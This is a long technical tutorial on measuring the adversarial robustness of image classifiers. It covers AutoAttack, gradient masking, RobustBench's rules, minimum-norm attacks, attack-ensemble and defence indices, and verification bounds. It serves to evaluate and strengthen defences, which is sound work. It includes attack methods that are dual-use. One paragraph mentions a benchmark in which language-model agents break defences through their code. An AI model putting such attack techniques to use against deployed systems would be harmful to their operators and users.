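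The tester must also choose a loss, usually cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Carlini and Wagner used a margin loss, the largest logit among the incorrect labels minus the logit of the correct label, which is positive exactly when the network is wrong. The DLR loss from the previous section divides this margin by another gap between logits.

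### AutoAttack's four components

These choices leave a lot of room for error. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that the loss under PGD levels off after a few steps when the step size is fixed, so a large number of steps doesn't make the attack strong. They proposed AutoAttack, a set of four attacks whose settings are the same for every network:

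- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It makes one run of 100 steps on the cross-entropy loss.
- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same search with a form of the DLR loss that pushes the image towards one chosen wrong label. It makes a separate run for each of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest alteration that produces a chosen wrong label, again for nine labels. It succeeds if that alteration fits within the budget.
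- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps the ones that help, with up to 5,000 queries to the network. It is a black-box attack, which means that it sees only the network's output scores and uses no gradients.

APGD begins with a step of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole permitted region. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step and resumes from the best point found so far if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks. APGD did better than the best of the six on 32 networks with the cross-entropy loss and on 35 with the DLR loss.

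AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Accuracy under the full set can therefore be lower than under any single attack. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 31.19% under the strongest single attack and 29.35% under all four. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still calls AutoAttack the standard tool.

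### Why the result is an upper bound

The score is an upper bound on the true adversarial accuracy, because a failed attack doesn't prove that an image is robust. If an attack on model A at ε = 8 missed the input with a radius of 3, the tester would report 50% instead of the true 40%. Adding attacks can lower the score but never raise it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that nobody can rule out stronger, undiscovered attacks.

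For a few networks, a proof limits how much further a stronger attack could lower the measured accuracy. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 network with 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and 32.24% certified accuracy, so its true adversarial accuracy is at most 0.4 points below the AutoAttack figure. Croce and Hein report a similar case on MNIST, with 93.96% under attack and 93.32% proved. In both cases the designers had trained the network to make proofs easy, so AutoAttack may be less accurate on other networks.

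### Gradient masking

A network can have adversarial examples close to its inputs and still give an attacker no useful gradient. This is called gradient masking, and multiplying the logits by a constant can cause it.

Suppose a network with the labels "cat", "dog" and "ship" is given an image of a cat in which only one entry matters. Raising that entry by t/255 raises the "dog" logit by 0.5t. The "dog" logit starts 2 below the "cat" logit, and the "ship" logit starts 10 below it. The "cat" and "dog" logits are equal at t = 4, so the robustness radius is 4/255. PGD with cross-entropy loss and steps of 2/255 reaches t = 6 on its third step, where the network classifies the image as "dog".

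Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change their order, so every prediction and every radius stays the same. But the logit for "dog" is now 200 below the logit for "cat", and softmax gives "dog" a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number that the common 32-bit format can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. The probability of "cat" becomes exactly 1, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes zero. PGD follows that gradient, so it doesn't move, and the tester would count the image as robust at 8/255.

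| At the unaltered image | Original logits | Logits × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness radius | 4/255 | 4/255 |
| Probability of "dog" | 0.12 | stored as 0 |
| Slope of cross-entropy (per unit of t) | 0.06 | 0 |
| Slope of the margin loss | 0.5 | 50 |
| Slope of the DLR loss | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The margin loss still works here because it uses the logits directly. The DLR loss doesn't change, since the factor of 100 cancels in the division. A random start might help in this example by landing near or past t = 4. On a real image it usually wouldn't, because random changes to thousands of entries largely cancel each other out.

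Croce and Hein found this problem in a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. Nearly all entries of its gradient were zero. APGD-CE lowered its accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while the targeted DLR attack lowered it to 41.16%. Dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD with cross-entropy much more effective.

Rounding and random noise also mask gradients. If a network first rounds every entry of its input to a multiple of 0.1, its output changes only in jumps and its gradient is zero everywhere else. Attackers get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which replaces the rounding with a smooth function when computing the gradient. If a network adds random noise to its computation, each gradient is noisy, so attackers use Expectation over Transformation, which averages the gradient over many draws of the noise.

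### How far published figures were off

Defensive distillation was an early defence that looked strong only because the attacks were weak. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that the problem was common. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that they described masked gradients as a systematic failure and broke seven defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. Researchers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, each designed for one specific defence. But a 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues, cited by Croce and colleagues, found that new adaptive attacks could still break many of the defences tested in this way.

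Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest 49 networks without random components, most of them from recent conference papers. Accuracy fell below the published figure for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight of these. The largest drop was on MNIST, from 64.25% to zero. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points above the published one, which came from an attack that needed much more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Croce and Hein also tested nine cases of networks with random components, using averaged gradients. Accuracy was below the published figure in all nine cases, and by more than 10 points in seven.

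The table below shows five of the CIFAR-10 networks, each named after the first author of the paper that introduced it. The budget is 8/255 in ℓ∞, except for Atzmon and Xiao, where it is 0.031, which is nearly equal. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Clean | Published | All four | APGD-CE | Targeted DLR | FAB | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry 2018 | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 |
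| Atzmon 2019 | 81.30 | 43.17 | 40.22 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 |
| Pang 2020 | 93.52 | 31.4 | 0.00 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 |
| Chan 2020 | 93.79 | 15.5 | 0.26 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 |
| Xiao 2020 | 79.28 | 52.4 | 18.50 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 |

Madry's network, an early product of adversarial training, gives similar results under all three gradient-based attacks. On each of the other four networks, at least one component attack fails badly, but no single component fails on all four. APGD-CE hardly affects Pang's network, although the DLR attack and FAB each break it on every image. FAB finds no adversarial examples for Xiao's network. The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable component over all 49 networks. The accuracy it left was never more than 12 points above that left by the best attack, while the largest gap was 89 points for APGD-CE, 70 for Square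 Attack and 59 for FAB.

Gradient masking is still a problem. Talluri summarises two studies from 2025. Kassis and colleagues found that the apparent robustness of diffusion purification, which uses a generative model to clean each image before classification, collapsed once they computed the gradients correctly and took enough random samples. Li and colleagues showed that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings.

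### Checking a reported score

One way to check an attack result is to give the attack more steps and restarts. If accuracy keeps falling, the original search was too short. If accuracy stops falling, the search may be complete or stuck. In the example with the multiplied logits, a million steps from the original image would achieve no more than one step.

Comparing white-box with black-box attacks also helps. White-box attackers have more information, so if they do worse, their gradients are probably misleading. RobustBench prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient-based attacks did. Croce and colleagues based this rule on Xiao's network, where Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points. When they ran the attack with 30 restarts instead of one, accuracy fell further, from 18.50% to 7.40%.

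A third check is to raise the budget. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The network must give the grey image a single label, so on CIFAR-10, with its ten equally common classes, adversarial accuracy can't exceed 10%. If the measured accuracy under an attack is 40% at this budget, the attack is missing adversarial examples.

The most demanding check is an adaptive attack. The RobustBench leaderboards for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain four cases in which researchers added a component to a robust network and others, or the leaderboard's maintainers, later recorded a stronger attack. Three of the additions are MeanSparse, which removes small deviations of internal features from their average. The fourth, a neural ODE block, passes the features through a differential equation. The adversarial accuracies, in per cent, are:

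| Addition and original network | Original network | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| Neural ODE, WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-70-16 (CIFAR-100) | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

Under AutoAttack, each addition appeared to improve accuracy by 1 to 5 points. The stronger attacks removed the whole gain and left every modified network slightly below the original. For MeanSparse, the attackers used APGD with BPDA. For the neural ODE, they created adversarial examples on a related network without the ODE block and tested them on the network with it. These figures are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the additions did harm, but there is no longer any evidence that the additions helped.

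### RobustBench's rules and the risk of a fixed test

Adaptive attacks take time and skill, and their results depend on who designs them. RobustBench argues that such evaluations cannot be standardised, and that a fixed set of attacks is accurate enough if the leaderboard limits which networks may enter. It excludes three kinds:

- Networks whose gradients are generally zero, for example because they round their inputs.
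- Networks with random components, whose answer for the same image can vary between runs.
- Networks that solve an optimisation problem for each image they classify, because computing gradients through this process is difficult or very expensive.

Croce and colleagues explain that defences of these kinds, unless they come with proofs, often make gradient-based attacks harder without improving robustness much. The rules exclude some designs that may be worthwhile, and the maintainers say they will relax the rules if reliable tests become available. New entries need a public paper and normally the trained weights, so that the maintainers can repeat the evaluation. If the designers supply only their own AutoAttack result, the leaderboard marks the entry as unverified. A separate column lists the lowest accuracy to which any attack has reduced each model.

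The main objection is that designers can fit their defences to the test, even without intending to cheat. A researcher who tries 20 designs and publishes the one with the best AutoAttack score will tend to pick a design whose weaknesses AutoAttack misses. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this danger and therefore invite outside evaluations. Croce and Hein had already described AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not the ultimate attack.

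The severity of the problem seems to depend on the type of network. For eleven CIFAR-10 entries that use adversarial training without such additions, the designers ran another strong attack, MultiTargeted, alongside AutoAttack. This lowered the scores by at most 0.13 points. For the networks with added components in the table above, the corresponding drop was 2 to 7 points. AutoAttack's figures are therefore more trustworthy for plain adversarial training than for networks with added components. But agreement between the two attacks is weaker evidence than a proof, since both rely on gradients and may miss the same examples. Talluri cites work by Guo and colleagues whose attack did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks.

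### The leading scores

The top network on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, has an adversarial accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. It is a WideResNet-94-16, a large convolutional network, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. The undefended network on the list has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and an adversarial accuracy of zero. Madry's network, from 2018, has an adversarial accuracy of 44.04%. The leaderboard has no entry newer than 2024.

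Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) later reported a higher result in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, with 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy. They used a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and learns how the patches relate to each other, and trained it on real and synthetic images. Accuracy under AutoAttack increased with both model size and training time, from 71.31% for the smaller model after 2,000 epochs to 72.17% for the larger model after 2,000 and 74.97% after 10,000.

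Some papers still report leaderboard figures that stronger attacks have lowered. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), for example, lists the MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%, although the best known attack reduces its accuracy to 73.10%. The paper mainly studies the clean accuracy that robust networks lose, but it also shows how far the best networks are above the average. The average adversarial accuracy is 53.44% over 98 CIFAR-10 networks and 46.69% over 30 ImageNet networks, where the budget is 4/255.

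*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports the accuracy of 17 RobustBench classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet images under both a 100-step PGD attack and AutoAttack. The eleven with the lowest accuracy under PGD scored between 38.8% and 53.6% under AutoAttack. The other six scored at least 56.1% under PGD, so at least one of them would probably exceed 53.6% under AutoAttack. The 17 classifiers do not include several newer networks that combine or modify existing ones.

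In these eleven cases, PGD, even with 100 steps, gave accuracies 2.3 to 6.0 points higher than AutoAttack. Some networks also ranked differently under the two attacks. A convolutional network from 2024 was more accurate than a small transformer under PGD (48.4% against 46.0%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (42.4% against 43.1%).

### Sampling error

A gap of 0.7 points on 1,000 images is only seven images, which may be due to chance. If a share p of n test images survives an attack, the standard error of that share is

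√(p(1 − p) / n).

For 60% measured on 1,000 images, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000) = 0.0155. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 3.0 percentage points, to each side, so it runs from 57% to 63%. With the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the interval is about ±1 point. Testers often use 1,000 images for ImageNet because the attacks take a lot of computation, and these scores are therefore less precise.

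The interval reflects only the sampling error from the choice of test images. It applies to accuracy under the attack that the tester ran. If that attack was weak, the true adversarial accuracy may be well below 57%, and testing more images would reduce the sampling error without correcting for the weak attack.

Comparisons between two networks are more precise if both are tested on the same images. Suppose that one network scores 62% and another 60% on 1,000 images. If each had its own random sample, the 95% interval for the difference would be about ±4.3 points, so a 2-point lead could easily be due to chance. Now suppose that they are tested on the same images and that their results differ on 60 of them, with the first network correct on 40 and the second on 20. The standard error of the difference is √(60 − 20²/1,000) / 1,000, or 0.77 points. The 95% interval is 2 ± 1.5 points, which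 excludes zero.

The network from Wu and colleagues scores 1.26 points higher than the top leaderboard entry. If the two scores are treated as independent, the interval around this difference is about ±1.2 points. Both networks were tested on the same CIFAR-10 images, so the real interval is probably narrower and the lead is unlikely to be due to sampling error. It could still disappear under a stronger attack, as the gains from MeanSparse did.

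### Automating the evaluation

AutoAttack's designers chose its four components by hand. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) instead used an algorithm to assemble sets of attacks from those components. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) also tested the software that runs the attacks. They compared 102 attacks on nine networks, with the same limit on computation for each attack. Their optimality score measures how close an attack comes to the best result from any tested attack over a range of budgets. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. The researchers attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A poor implementation of a strong attack can therefore give a misleading score.

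Talluri's Auto-ART, published in 2026, tries to detect masked gradients before the expensive attacks begin. It computes three signals:

- The average length of the loss gradient over the test images, with a warning threshold of 0.1.
- The difference between white-box and black-box results, with a threshold of 0.15.
- The sensitivity of the gradient to small random noise in the image, with a threshold of 0.1.

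If at least two of the signals exceed their thresholds, the system flags the network and selects different attacks. A separate score, RDI, gives a quick estimate of robustness by measuring how well the network's internal features separate the classes. Auto-ART then attacks the network under several norms and reports the worst and average results. On ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, accuracy under the worst norm averaged 23.5 points lower than under ℓ∞ alone.

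Talluri reports that the screening detected 11 of 12 known cases of gradient masking (92%, with a 95% interval from 64% to 100%). Talluri chose the threshold for gradient length using the same 12 cases, so the detection rate on new networks may well be lower. The rate fell to 67% without the gradient-length signal and was 75% with that signal alone.

The design can also miss masking caused by a flat loss, because long gradients trigger the first signal and a flat loss has short ones. In the cat example, multiplying the logits by 100 reduces the gradient to zero, and a little random noise would leave it at zero, so neither the first nor the third signal would exceed its threshold. The difference between white-box and black-box results might reveal the masking, but one signal isn't enough to raise a flag.

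Long gradients can also be a sign of ordinary weakness, because they mean that small changes to the image raise the loss quickly. Two of the ten RobustBench networks exceeded the threshold for gradient length, and they had the lowest adversarial accuracy of the ten. The 49 networks that Croce and Hein tested included one of these two, by Wong and colleagues (2020). Their gradient-based attacks lowered its accuracy to between 43% and 46%, while Square Attack lowered it only to 53%. Gradient-based attacks normally do better than Square Attack on a network without masking, so the warning was probably a false alarm.

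The claimed time savings are also uncertain. Talluri says that screening is about 30 times faster than AutoAttack, but the paper gives two different times for a full AutoAttack run, about 360 seconds in one place and 5,420 seconds for a large network in another. The first matches the claim, but with the second, screening in about 15 seconds would be roughly 360 times faster.

Language-model agents could automate adaptive attacks. Talluri describes a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, AutoAdvExBench, in which agents try to break defences by working with their code. The best agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. A stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the research defences.

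## Attacks that find the smallest perturbation

A fixed-budget attack looks for an adversarial example within one budget ε, and the tester has to run it again for every other ε. A minimum-norm attack estimates the robustness radius itself. For an image x with correct label y, it tries to solve

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ and f_y(x + δ) < f_j(x + δ) for some j ≠ y.

Running the attack once per image gives an estimate of adversarial accuracy at every perturbation budget. But the search can stop at an adversarial example that isn't the nearest one, so the estimated radius may be too large.

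### DeepFool

For the two-class linear classifier described earlier, with score f(x) = w·x + b, the smallest ℓ2 alteration is perpendicular to the boundary:

δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖².

If w = (3, 4), b = −3.5 and the image x has two entries, 0.6 and 0.55, then f(x) = 0.5 and ‖w‖² = 25, so δ = (−0.06, −0.08). This perturbation has length 0.1 and moves the image exactly to the decision boundary.

At each step, the attack in *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current image. It computes the distance to the boundary with each rival label j, |f_j − f_y| / ‖∇f_j − ∇f_y‖, and moves the image to the nearest boundary. It stops when the predicted label changes. Because the steps often end almost exactly on the boundary, the attack then lengthens the total perturbation by 2%.

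On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 norm, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. This comparison favors DeepFool, because FGSM used the same ε for every image and is designed for ℓ∞, not ℓ2. The comparison with the search method of Szegedy and colleagues is fairer. On a small CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 3.0% of the image's norm and took 0.22 seconds each to compute, while the older method's averaged 3.9% and took more than 7 seconds.

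Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that their method, DeepFool, is greedy and may miss the smallest alteration. Suppose that only one entry of an image matters, and that raising it by s/255 changes the margin of the correct label over its rival to 8 − 2s − s². The margin reaches zero at s = 2, so the radius is 2/255. At s = 0 the margin is 8 and falls at a rate of 2, so the linear approximation reaches zero at s = 4. DeepFool moves there and stops because the label has changed, which makes its alteration twice as large as necessary.

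### Fast Minimum-Norm

A better attack would continue after its first success. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, proposed one that works for ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises a weighted sum of the alteration's size and the margin, and it needs many steps to find the right weight for each image. Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) has no such weight. It alternates between two steps:

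- The budget step changes ε. Until the attack has found an adversarial example, it sets ε to the distance at which a linear approximation predicts an error. After that, it lowers ε by a small fraction whenever the current image is adversarial and raises it by a small fraction whenever it isn't. It never keeps an ε larger than the smallest successful alteration when it lowers the budget.
- The direction step moves the image in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, then projects it back into the budget and the permitted pixel range.

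The fractions shrink during the run, so the budget swings less around the boundary. In the example above, the budget starts at 4, as in DeepFool. If the image always uses the whole budget and the fractions are 30%, 25%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, the budget then goes through 2.8, 2.1, 1.68, 1.93, 2.13 and 2.02, ending within 1% of the true radius.

On a real image, these swings also let the attack move along the boundary towards closer points. It can still settle at a point that is closer than nearby boundary points but not the closest overall. Testers can also start it from an image of another class, which may lead it to a different part of the boundary.

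### From distances to a robustness curve

Take model A again, with radii of 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 9, 9, 9 and 9 in units of 1/255. Suppose that one run per image finds adversarial examples at distances 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 9, 9, 10 and 12. The tester can now count the distances above any budget:

| Budget ε (in 1/255) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True adversarial accuracy | 90% | 50% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
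| Estimate from the attack | 90% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 20% |

An attack cannot find a distance smaller than the true radius, so the estimated curve lies on or above the true one. The error varies along the curve. Here the estimate is exact at 8/255 and 20 points too high at 9/255.

### The best result in a pool of attacks

Different attacks often do best on different images. For the comparison of 102 attacks mentioned earlier, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, therefore kept the smallest distance that any attack found for each image. The resulting curve, sometimes called the attack frontier, is the lowest one that the pool can produce. Their optimality score, which Scionis and colleagues call the Attack Optimality Index (AOI), compares each attack's curve with the frontier:

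AOI = (A(0) · ε₀ − S) / (A(0) · ε₀ − S*).

Here A(0) is clean accuracy, ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero, and S and S* are the areas under the attack's curve and the frontier, respectively, from 0 to ε₀. An attack scores 100% if it matches the frontier and 0% if it causes no correctly classified image to be misclassified within ε₀.

For example, suppose that two attacks, P and Q, produce these distances on five images, the first of which the network already misclassifies:

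| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack P | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Attack Q | 0 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Best of both | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

The frontier reaches zero at ε₀ = 6, and A(0) · ε₀ = 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. Each area is the mean distance when distances above 6 are counted as 6, which gives 3.6 for P, 3.4 for Q and 3.2 for the frontier. The index is therefore (4.8 − 3.6) / (4.8 − 3.2) = 75% for P and 87.5% for Q. Without this cap, attack P has the smaller mean distance (4.0 against 4.2), but it scores lower because the index does not measure how far a distance exceeds ε₀.

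The index is also sensitive to the most robust image, which sets ε₀. If both attacks needed a distance of 60 on image 5, P would score 98.8% and Q 97.1%. Yet Q's distances on the other images would add up to 15, while the smaller of the two attacks' distances on each of those images would add up to 10. An attack can therefore score close to 100% despite large errors on most images.

Cinà and colleagues allowed each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They also included fixed-budget attacks such as APGD, doubling the perturbation budget after each failure or halving it after each success until they had one budget that failed and one that worked. They then repeatedly halved the gap between the two. The best scores on CIFAR-10 were 98.4% for ℓ0, 93.2% for ℓ1, 92.9% for ℓ2 and 97.6% for ℓ∞. The best ℓ∞ score came from a fixed-budget attack, targeted APGD. For ℓ2, FMN scored 90.8%,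 while two implementations of DeepFool scored only 41% and 32%. The better of these two used about a quarter of its allowed passes, as expected, since DeepFool stops at its first success.

"Optimal" here means only the best in the pool. Adding a stronger attack would lower the frontier and the existing attacks' scores. If every attack in the pool missed the same adversarial examples, perhaps because of gradient masking, they could all score 100% and still be wrong. Pintor and colleagues note that most attacks are variations of the same technique and tend to fail together, so this is a realistic concern.

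On small networks, exact methods can measure how far the best result from a pool of attacks is from the true radius. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, did this for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The best of seven attacks overestimated the true radius by between 2.04% and 4.65% on average. The error was so regular that the true radius could be predicted closely from the attack's result. Exact methods are too slow to repeat this check on the large networks that lead the rankings.

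### Attack ensembles with a limited number of queries

Running a whole pool on every new network would take a lot of computation. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published smaller sets of attacks that come close to the frontier with a chosen number of queries, counting each forward or backward pass as one query. Their pool has seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN and a new version of APGD that adjusts its budget as it runs. Most of the attacks can also restart from random points, and all of them can target each of the nine most likely wrong labels.

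The selection starts with no attacks. At each stage, it gives more queries to whichever attack would raise the average AOI most per extra query. It stops at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so a tester can start with 4,000 queries and continue later. For ℓ∞, the smallest ensemble uses 800 queries on FMN and the other 3,200 on the new version of APGD.

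The researchers used 30 defended networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each network and norm. They chose the ensembles using 17 of the networks and tested them on the other 13. The average AOI differed by less than 0.4 points between the two groups, so the selection had not overfitted to the first 17.

They then compared the ensembles with AutoAttack. Since AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, they ran it at ten budgets per network and joined the results with straight lines. The table shows the results for the 12,000-query ensemble on the 13 held-out networks. The standard budgets for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ are 12, 0.5 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 40, 3 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

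| | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AOI, AutoAttack | 97.8% | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| Average AOI, ensemble | 98.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Networks where the ensemble's AOI is at least as high | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Networks where the ensemble's accuracy at the standard budget is at least as low | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Average accuracy at the standard budget, compared with AutoAttack | 0.6 points lower | 1.5 points lower | 0.2 points higher |

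The results are strongest for ℓ2, where the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack at the standard budget on all 13 networks, even with 4,000 queries. On one ImageNet network, accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the largest ensemble, so AutoAttack had missed many adversarial examples. For ℓ∞, AutoAttack was slightly better at the standard budget, using at most about 6,700 queries per image. For ℓ0, there is no AutoAttack result to compare with, but the largest ensemble had an AOI between 98.1% and 99.8% on every held-out network.

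The AOI rows are weaker evidence than the accuracy rows. The frontier comes from the same pool as the ensembles, so an ensemble would approach 100% with enough queries even if the whole pool shared a weakness. The straight lines may also put AutoAttack at a disadvantage, because they lie above the real curve where it flattens. Accuracy at the standard budget has neither problem, since a lower figure means the attack found more adversarial examples.

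The pool contains only white-box, gradient-based attacks, so it can't reliably test networks that mask their gradients, as Scionis and colleagues acknowledge. AutoAttack at least includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

### The Defense Optimality Index

With the 12,000-query ensemble, the researchers also ranked the 30 defences over the whole curve. For each image, they took the largest estimated radius that any of the compared networks had. These radii define the defence frontier, the curve of an imaginary network that is as robust on every image as the best real one. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is

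DOI = area under the network's curve / area under the defence frontier.

Suppose the radii of models A and B are for the same ten images, listed in the same order. The larger radius on each image is then 0, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 9, 9, 9 and 9, for a total of 63. Model A's DOI is 45/63 = 71% and model B's is 54/63 = 86%.

Because the area under a curve equals the mean radius, the DOI is a network's mean estimated radius divided by that of the frontier. The denominator is the same for all networks tested on the same images and norm, so the DOI ranks them in the same order as their mean radii. Adding a network with very large radii would lower the other networks' DOIs without changing their order. DOIs from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same set of networks.

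The networks' rankings depended heavily on the norm. A network by Gowal and colleagues, trained for ℓ∞, had the highest ℓ∞ score on CIFAR-10 (87.7%) but came 16th of 20 for ℓ2. One by Jiang and colleagues, trained for ℓ1, came first for ℓ1 and third for both ℓ0 and ℓ2, but 16th for ℓ∞. On ImageNet, however, three networks by Singh and colleagues were among the top four for every norm. The number of queries mattered much less. Six of the eight rankings (four norms on two data sets) were the same at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries.

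The ensembles can also save work when a developer compares a new defence with an old one. If the new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is below the old defence's curve after 12,000, the developer can reject the new one without further tests, since more queries can only lower its curve. This doesn't prove that the old defence is more robust, because the old defence's curve is an upper bound that a stronger attack might lower.

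### One budget or the whole curve

The rankings also depend on ε. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε, nearly every defence changed rank, and under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places.

Some of these changes in rank may be due to chance. At the standard ℓ2 budget, five CIFAR-10 defences had accuracies between 64.2% and 65.8%, a range of 16 images in 1,000. Other reversals are too large to be due to chance. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a network by Maini and colleagues had an accuracy of 58.9%, against 71.1% for a 2023 network by Wang, Pang and colleagues. At larger budgets Maini's network is the more accurate of the two, and its DOI is slightly higher (60.4% against 59.5%).

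Which of the two networks is better depends on whether alterations larger than 0.5 matter. The main argument for a fixed budget is that it defines how large an alteration the attacker can make. Beyond the budgets that RobustBench uses, a changed prediction may not be a mistake. A common budget also lets researchers compare a new result with published ones without retesting the old networks. The DOI doesn't require choosing a budget, but it counts every budget up to the point where the last image fails, including budgets that may not matter to anyone. If the area were computed only up to 0.5, Wang's network would probably have a clear lead.

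A curve is more informative than a score at a single budget, because that score can rise without a matching gain in general robustness. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* shows curves for two networks, trained on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing images, that bend close to their training budget of 0.1. This could mean that training pushed many radii just past the budget used in the test, which raises the score without making the network much more robust in general. The paper acknowledges that comparing curves still requires a way to tell small perturbations from large ones, especially when the curves cross.

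The two approaches are compatible, because a tester can read the accuracy at any agreed budget from the curve. Problems arise mainly when a single number, such as the area under the curve, replaces it. The area depends on clean accuracy, since a misclassified image adds nothing to it. Cinà and colleagues warn that this makes raw areas unsuitable for comparing attacks on different networks. It also affects comparisons of defences, because a network can make up for low clean accuracy with very large radii on the images it classifies correctly. Plotting the curve only up to the largest budget at which the labels stay valid, and marking the accuracy at the standard budget, avoids most of these problems.

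### Adversarial hypervolume

A robustness curve records only whether the prediction is correct. In *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024) proposed the adversarial hypervolume, which also includes the network's confidence. For each budget, an attack looks for the lowest margin between the probability of the correct label and that of the most probable other label, with negative margins counted as zero. The adversarial hypervolume is the area under the curve of this lowest margin against the budget, averaged over the images. They approximated it with ten equally spaced budgets, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

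Hypervolume can separate networks with similar adversarial accuracy, but overconfidence also raises it. When Guo and colleagues removed the synthetic images from the training data of their own CIFAR-10 network, its adversarial accuracy at 8/255 fell from 54.7% to 40.8%, while its hypervolume rose from 0.46 to 0.56. They attribute the rise to overconfident predictions and recommend reporting both measures.

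Multiplying all the logits by a constant has a similar effect. In the earlier cat example, the factor of 100 would raise the margin from 0.76 to almost 1 and keep it there until just before the boundary at 4/255. The hypervolume would rise, but the robustness radius would stay the same.

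## Proofs that no adversarial example exists

An adversarial example may still exist when an attack fails. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that none exists. It calculates bounds on the logits that hold for every altered image within the attack budget, because there are too many to check one by one. For a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets each of the 3,072 entries take up to 17 stored values, which allows about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images.

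### Interval bounds

Consider an image with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a network that labels it "uniform" or "edge". The network has two ReLUs:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁).

The "edge" logit is h₁ + h₂, and the "uniform" logit is always 0.3. Suppose both pixels have a brightness of 0.5, so the correct label is "uniform". The margin of "uniform" over "edge" is m = 0.3 − h₁ − h₂, which is 0.3 for the unaltered image.

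With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, each pixel can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries these ranges through the network one operation at a time:

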